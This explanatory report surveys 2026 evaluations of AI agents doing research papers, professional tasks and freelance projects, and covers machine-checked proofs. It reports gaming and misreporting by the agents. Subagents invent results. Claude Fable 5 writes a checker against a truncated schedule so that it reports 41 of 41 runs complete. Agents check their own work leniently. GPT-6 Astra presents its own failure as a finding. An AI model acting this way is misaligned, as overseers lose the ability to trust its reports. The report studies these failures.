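For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional computing for experiments, and full web access. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model use a computer and delegate tasks to copies of itself. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

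Both graders rejected the papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

In the TabPFN run, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The grader, Viet Nguyen, agreed from experience that the tested signals don't work, but called the broader conclusion "a huge leap". Nguyen also recognised that the detector the agent proposed instead was essentially other people's published work, which a reviewer from a neighbouring field could easily have missed.

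Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without much creativity. When AI reviewers objected to the design of an experiment, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed the claim.
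- They didn't backtrack effectively. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, and never changed direction again with more than 100 hours left.
- They managed resources badly. Both left over half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have got them rejected at NeurIPS.

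The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced code to reproduce their results. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, said the later ideas "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded one after another.

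Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. An independent reviewer wouldn't have held that against it. But many of the criticisms, such as those of the hand-picked data and the confusing prose, don't depend on preferring another approach, and the AI reviewers had raised several of them too.

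No human researchers did the task under the same conditions. The original authors had spent much longer on their papers, and a good researcher with six days might also have produced something weak. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design or interpretation.

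To see whether OpenClaw had caused the faults, the team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent found a dataset with real differences between the known cases and the new ones, which was a clear improvement on the first run, where the differences were mostly artificial. It then spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for large experiments or for writing. The result had many of the same faults. Both models have since been overtaken, and the team planned further tests with newer ones.

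### Newer models on scientists' own questions

A similar test from October 2026 included some of those newer models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-up studies to their own papers. The scientists also stated what a successful study would have to achieve. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 studies, with access to the original papers, code and data and no time limit.

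None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. In 114 of them, the grading found at least one breach of research integrity, most often a mismatch between the paper and its code or a number that contradicted the records. But the agents differed a great deal:

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity check | Share of the scientists' criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 60% |
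| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, so the August results probably understate what the best agents could do by October. The headline result of zero doesn't show this progress because a paper counted only if it met every condition. An agent that met each of 20 independent conditions 95 per cent of the time would meet all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. Some conditions concerned records that human authors don't normally supply, such as a time-stamped plan, and 128 papers had missing or inadequate files or records.

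Another weakness is that GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own, against criteria set by scientists. This could have favoured it over the other agents, but such a bias can't easily explain why all 15 of its own papers failed.

Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 attempts and found that some of the old faults persisted. In 58 attempts, the agents had checked their own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the schedule, and then wrote a program that compared the completed runs with the schedule instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 out of 41 complete. In 34 attempts, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall without trying to fix it.

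AI reviewers rated five papers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), where an AI also chose the questions, somewhat more favorably. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, and a second model agreed in some of its reviews. Neither rated any of them a clear accept for a main conference. Both rated the papers higher for correctness than for novelty, but they had access only to the papers and the web, so they couldn't check the reported results against the logs.

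### Work that somebody needs

Employers and clients have a more practical reason to judge carefully, because they have to use the work they accept. Epoch AI, the research group that tested AI detectors, built a test from its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. It grades AI output against the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

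Staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that the models could take over 65 per cent of the work. The requirements they missed also tended to be the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

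Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks.

The tasks come from one small organisation with a house style, and managers also send back many human drafts. Still, the test can show success as well as failure. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, and this kind of reliance on a model's output is better evidence of capability than praise for it.

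The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects from 23 fields. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2025) created it to measure whether agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

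The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2026 scores for newer models of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 matched the professional on about 38 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Newer models have come out since, so the best current rate is probably higher.

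Some of the improvement came from the set-up. The agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50, because it costs more to run. The larger budget makes it harder to compare the models fairly, but it is still far below the average price of the human work.

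The index is meant to show what a paying client would accept, but the evaluators aren't the clients. A real client might take a slightly worse logo for a tenth of the price, in which case the automation rate understates how useful the agents are. The rate could also overstate how close they are to replacing freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas much professional work involves finding out what is needed.

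The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it matched the humans' overall acceptance rate on older models, about 3 per cent. But when the judge evaluated two newer models, it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rates.

One bathroom design shows how such a mistake can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to find this out. Conference reviewers have the same problem when they read a paper without its code. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress between human evaluations.

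### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can settle whether a mathematical result is correct without any audience. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof, even if the text around it is elegant.

Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's AI produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In December 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects in number theory called class groups. AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

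Repeated attempts don't weaken the evidence from a sound proof checker. A weak paper may eventually find a lenient reviewer, but a false proof has practically no chance of passing the checker, however many are tried. The number of failures and any human guidance still matter for predicting whether the system will solve the next problem, because the checker examines only the finished proof, not how it was produced.

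People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", a checker would correctly accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but that proof wouldn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

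People still have to judge how important a theorem is, because a proof checker tests only whether the proof is correct. It would accept a correct proof that 7,919 is prime, just as it would accept the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem or GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the Erdős conjectures. Mathematicians had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so the machine-checked version made an old result more certain, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solutions established new results.
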